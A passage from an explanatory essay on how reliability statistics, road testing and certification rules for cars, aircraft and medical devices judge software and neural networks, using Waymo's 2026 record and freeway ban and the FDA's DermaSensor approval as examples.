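Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another s hours is

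t / (t + s),

so there is an even chance that it will last another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will last another million hours is about 1 in 1,000. Even so, they don't consider one failure in a billion hours an unreasonable requirement. At that rate, there is still about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

They don't think proofs remove the difficulty either, since a proof can contain mistakes or misdescribe the real product. If a proof is wrong, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high.

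The requirement is less extreme for cars, because human drivers cause deaths more often than airliners' computers do. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. They would also have to run the same software throughout, since under *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles count as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version.

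### What earlier evidence can add

These calculations leave out what engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, include this knowledge by using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. The conservative version needs only a few beliefs that an assessor can justify, and uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

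In a simple case, the assessor has confidence c that the death rate is at most q, and wants to show that it is at most p, a higher rate. The least favourable prior puts probability c exactly on q and the rest just above p. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

c·e^(−qn) / (c·e^(−qn) + (1 − c)·e^(−pn)).

Suppose an assessor starts out 90% confident that a vehicle's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Then 76 million miles without a death are enough to make the assessor 95% confident that the vehicle's rate is no higher than the human rate. Starting at 80% confidence raises the requirement to 159 million miles, and starting at 50% raises it to 300 million. The last figure is more than Kalra and Paddock's, so a prior belief that weak does not reduce the mileage needed.

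The assessor therefore needs good reasons to be confident before the test. A follow-up paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), explains that machine learning rules out most of the established ways to get them. Proofs about a controller or a guard could supply some of these reasons, as could measured violation rates for the networks that process camera images, and neither would have to establish the car's safety on its own.

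Salako and Muhammad describe two further uses of these methods. A company can begin with a few cars, to limit the harm from an undiscovered fault, and add more as it accumulates miles without failure. It can also count some of the miles driven with older software if it can justify assuming that the new version is an improvement.

### Waymo's record up to mid-2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

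| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with injuries, regardless of fault, while human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance. This difference is too large to be due to chance. Waymo raised the human figure to account for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but without this adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%.

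Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, although its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a longer period and a different kind of crash.

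This is good evidence that people can tolerate some counterexamples. The networks in these cars almost certainly make mistakes, yet the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The result applies to the whole service, including the remote staff who advise cars in unusual situations, so we can't infer the networks' error rates from it.

Waymo says the record doesn't cover enough miles to compare deaths separately. At the average American rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would be only weak evidence of an improvement. The comparison also pools many software versions, leaves out freeways, and comes from cities with hardly any snow. It adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day. Waymo also says the record isn't meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough, which it decides by other methods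 before each release.

### A good average and a repeatable defect

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones despite corrective measures. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the closure. The company then stopped freeway rides in every market, the second time that year it had halted them in California over safety problems (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

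The ban doesn't contradict the 82% figure, which covers only injury crashes on surface streets. But even an average that included freeways could hide a defect of this kind. Suppose the cars enter a closure once per million miles, and one in 20 of these incidents injures someone. This would add 0.05 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%. Over 271 million miles, that is about 14 extra injury crashes, roughly the amount by which the total of 180 would vary by chance. Yet the people working in the closures would bear much of the added risk.

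Software defects also repeat in a way that human mistakes usually don't. If one driver in 10,000 misreads a closure, and each driver errs independently, the chance that three in a row misread it is one in a trillion. Cars with the same software may all misread the same layout, so the first car's mistake makes the next two much more likely. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the software's errors cluster, as they do across consecutive video frames.

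Regulators acted before anyone was hurt, because the cars kept breaking a simple rule. They treated the incidents much as an exhaustive verifier treats counterexamples, except that they responded to a repeated failure rather than a single one. Acting this way seems reasonable when the failure is easy to reproduce and could kill a road worker. A low average failure rate is better evidence about failures that have many unrelated causes, because no single fix would prevent most of them.

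Waymo can correct a defect in its whole fleet at once, which is impossible with human drivers. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except a long run without failures. For construction closures, that run can consist of closures alone, since another 100 million miles on city streets would provide almost no evidence about how the software handles them. If the corrected software handled 300 independently chosen closures without a mistake, Waymo could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of closures chosen in the same way.

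## What certification rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices ask for

California's regulators could act on the record of Waymo's cars on public roads, but certifiers usually have to decide before a product has much of a record. They can ask the maker for a proof, a measured failure rate, or evidence of careful development. Rules for cars and aircraft rely mostly on careful development, along with numerical targets for the whole vehicle, while regulators of medical devices openly accept measured error rates. None of the rules discussed here requires a proof about a neural network or treats a network's violation rate as sufficient on its own.

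### Standards for carmakers

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions. In its 2018 edition, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could still prevent harm. The ratings determine a level from A to D. At level D, random hardware failures should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. The standard gives no failure rate for software, only methods for designing, reviewing and testing it.

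A network that fails to detect a pedestrian may not be malfunctioning in this sense, since every chip and line of code may be working as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards. Under this standard, the maker searches for situations in which the system is unsafe, reduces the risk, and sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as a maximum collision rate whose value the maker chooses.

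ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. The maker derives requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, then argues from evidence that the component meets them. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use, but sets no pass mark for performance. A violation rate or a proof could serve as evidence under any of these standards except the hardware part of ISO 26262. The maker would still have to justify the choice of inputs and explain how the network's errors affect the vehicle.

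### The European Union's indicative death rate

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It leaves the acceptance criteria to the maker, but a footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The maker may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", meaning that the overall risk is no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

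By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. For most uses, EU law still limits a maker to 1,500 new vehicles of each type per year, and 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would need more than two years to accumulate those hours. The approval authority therefore can't wait for such evidence, and instead reviews the maker's documents, audits its safety management and tests selected situations.

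The suggested death rate also doesn't translate into a single error rate for a network, because the number of errors it permits depends on what share of them would be fatal.

Other parts of the regulation resemble the properties that exhaustive verifiers check. When another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the closing speed and β is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, usually 6 metres per second squared. The vehicle has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The requirement applies in all weather, provided the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

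Any collision within these limits violates the requirement, however rare it is. But the authority tests only some of the possible cut-ins, so a pass doesn't prove that the vehicle meets the requirement. Engineers could try to prove that the braking logic meets it when given the correct position and speed of the other road user. As with the pedestrian detector, they couldn't prove that the cameras will always supply the correct values.

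The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended these rules in March, left the suggested death rate unchanged but added stricter requirements for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions in the direction of travel. The general formula does not require a car closing at 30 km/h to avoid a collision if someone cuts in less than 0.94 seconds, or about 8 metres, ahead. This exception does not apply to a parking car, so it has to drive slowly enough to stop for whatever might appear. The stricter rule seems reasonable, because driving slowly in a car park is little inconvenience.

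### A careful and competent driver

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Edits listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) number it 185. According to the British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the regulation should come into force in early 2027 and requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must present a safety case, show that their simulations and their track and road tests are suitable, and monitor the vehicles in use.

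Britain plans to apply the same standard. The Department for Transport's draft principles describe how a careful and competent driver behaves, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department considered adding a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it. Britain has too few automated vehicles to show whether they meet such a target, local accident records are not always reliable, and collision figures would arrive only after the authorisation decision. The department also says that expecting no collisions would be unrealistic.

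A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo's comparison with human drivers in general therefore doesn't directly show that its cars meet this standard. If impaired and distracted drivers covered 10% of the miles but caused half of the injury crashes, the other drivers' crash rate would be 56% of the average, and Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 68% compared with them. That would still be a large difference, but the true shares of miles and crashes are uncertain.

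Judging behaviour lets a regulator apply the standard to a single incident, such as a car entering a closed construction site, which a careful driver would not do. A single crash can't show that a fleet exceeds a permitted crash rate. But the behavioural standard is vague, and people in the department's own workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous. A network's violation rate could support the case for authorisation but wouldn't settle whether the car drives carefully.

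The principles are not yet in use. The consultation on them closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Aviation rules set numerical limits for system failures, with stricter limits for more severe consequences. Software is assigned a level instead of a numerical limit. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software since 2011, lists the objectives developers must meet at each level.

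| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour, large aeroplanes | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains the reasoning in a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Engineers assume that only hardware fails at random. Software errors are development mistakes, which a rigorous process should make sufficiently unlikely. When engineers calculate a system's failure probability, they therefore include the computer and the sensors that feed it, but not the program. Under the DO-333 supplement, developers can choose to replace some tests with proofs.

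Neural networks don't fit this process well. Developers of ordinary software trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but a network's individual weights can't be traced this way. Developers also measure how much of the code their tests run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every neuron takes part in processing every input, so a single test can give 100% coverage by this measure.

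The usual calculation also has no place for a network's measured error rate. A developer who finds a mistake in ordinary software normally corrects it, whereas a network's developer expects some errors to remain and can estimate how common they are. Treating that estimate as a failure probability gives a result that is far too high. Even if the network makes no errors on a million independent test images, the 3/n bound at 10 images a second is about 0.1 errors an hour, more than 10,000 times the limit for a major failure.

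### What aviation regulators propose for networks

EASA's concept paper still emphasizes development but also requires measurement. Developers have to document how they collected the data and trained the network. If the safety assessment is quantitative, they must also estimate the probability of each way the network can fail, add a margin for the difference between its performance in tests and in use, and work out how later processing changes the result. For example, software that ignores an isolated wrong frame would reduce the probability of failure. EASA warns that these error rates are averages, and suggests looking for conditions in which errors are more common and restricting the network's use in them. It also acknowledges that relating machine learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult.

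At first, EASA will accept networks only where the assurance level is C or lower. Software whose failure could cause a midair collision would normally need level A or B, so the restriction would probably exclude collision-avoidance networks like those for ACAS Xu, even though verifiers can prove many of their properties.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA (2026) has also consulted on a new version of its concept paper, which covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present.

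The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 or ED-324. It covers the training data, the design and testing of the model, and checks that the network still performs as well once installed on the aircraft's computer. Its first version will apply only to levels C and D. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, targeted for December 31, 2026.

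According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft concentrates too much on development and too little on the finished network. The FAA expects evidence about the network itself, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, and how much those outputs change when the input changes slightly.

It has already agreed on how to certify one network, which Collins Aerospace built to recommend cruising altitudes. The evidence included test results for accuracy and reliability as well as a description of the training. This is the aviation example closest to quantitative verification, but the function is only level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

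### Medical devices with published error rates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves diagnostic tests that are sometimes wrong. In its 2007 statistical guidance, the FDA asks test makers to report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it clears. It also asks for confidence intervals on both. One minus the sensitivity is a violation rate for the property "the test detects the disease", where the input distribution comes from the study's patients.

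In January 2024, the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light on a suspicious patch of skin and uses machine learning to advise doctors who aren't skin specialists. In the maker's main study, it flagged 214 of 224 skin cancers, a sensitivity of 96% (95% confidence interval about 92% to 98%). It also flagged about 1,075 of the 1,355 harmless patches, so its specificity was only 21%.

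Those ten cancers are counterexamples, so the device would fail exhaustive verification. But primary care doctors caught only about 83% of the cancers without the device, and the FDA could weigh the additional cancers found against the additional false alarms. A doctor also still decides whether to refer the patient. The device's errors are common enough that a few hundred cancers give a useful estimate of a 4% miss rate. In aviation, where a failure must happen less than once in a billion hours, a few hundred flights would give almost no information about its rate.

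Besides the published rates, the FDA reviews how the maker developed and tested the software, and it considers the device's benefits and risks for its stated use. The same sensitivity might therefore be unacceptable in a device that replaced the doctor.

### Who sets the threshold and who bears the failures

One reason to let makers propose a threshold is that they know their product and the conditions in which it will operate, but they also gain from a lenient one. When the EU regulation was in draft, the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, objected to letting carmakers define their own acceptance criteria and wanted authorities to set acceptable safety levels instead. The final text left the choice to carmakers, within the requirement that automated driving be no more dangerous than manual driving. Under the 2026 amendment, the approval authority sets the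 criteria for passing the tests for cars that park themselves.

A threshold for overall risk can also hide an increase in harm to one group. Suppose that, over the same long period, a manually driven service kills six passengers and four pedestrians, while an automated one kills one passenger and seven pedestrians. The automated service causes eight deaths instead of ten, so it meets the EU's definition of acceptable overall risk, but it kills 75% more pedestrians. The EU regulation forbids putting the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside, but a car could follow that rule and still detect pedestrians poorly. Britain's draft principles address the shift in risk more directly, with an instruction to makers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

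Averages can hide the same problem in medicine. The device in the DermaSensor study missed ten of 224 cancers, a sensitivity of 96%. That figure would have been the same if those ten had been the only cancers in patients with dark skin. The study had too few melanomas in some groups to measure performance well, and the FDA required the maker to test the device further in those groups after authorisation. Patients who bear the risk of a device's errors also stand to benefit from it, but pedestrians may bear the risk of automated taxis without ever riding in one.

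### What a maker must do about a known counterexample

A product can remain legal after someone finds a counterexample. Under European aviation rules, manufacturers must collect and investigate reports of failures and tell the regulator about any that could be unsafe. If the regulator finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive setting the required action and the deadline. For neural networks, EASA also wants manufacturers to set thresholds in advance for performance in service, so that they notice when the assumptions behind the approval no longer hold.

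Under ISO 21448, carmakers have a similar task. Once they know of a hazardous situation, they have to reduce its risk or justify accepting the risk that remains. This duty continues after approval in the EU, where the maker stays responsible for the system's safety throughout its life.

These rules depend on the harm a failure could do, which makes sense for neural networks. AutoAttack found a counterexample near every test image for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, and nobody could investigate each one as a separate defect. But a failure that keeps happening on real roads, like the one at construction closures, needs to be corrected.

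The choice of correction affects how much of the earlier evidence remains valid. A rule that overrides the network in one situation leaves its outputs elsewhere unchanged, so engineers can concentrate on testing the rule and when it activates. Retraining can change any output, so the old proofs and violation rates may not apply to the new network. FDA guidance from December 2024 partly addresses this by letting makers of AI devices submit a plan for future changes, including the tests that each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.
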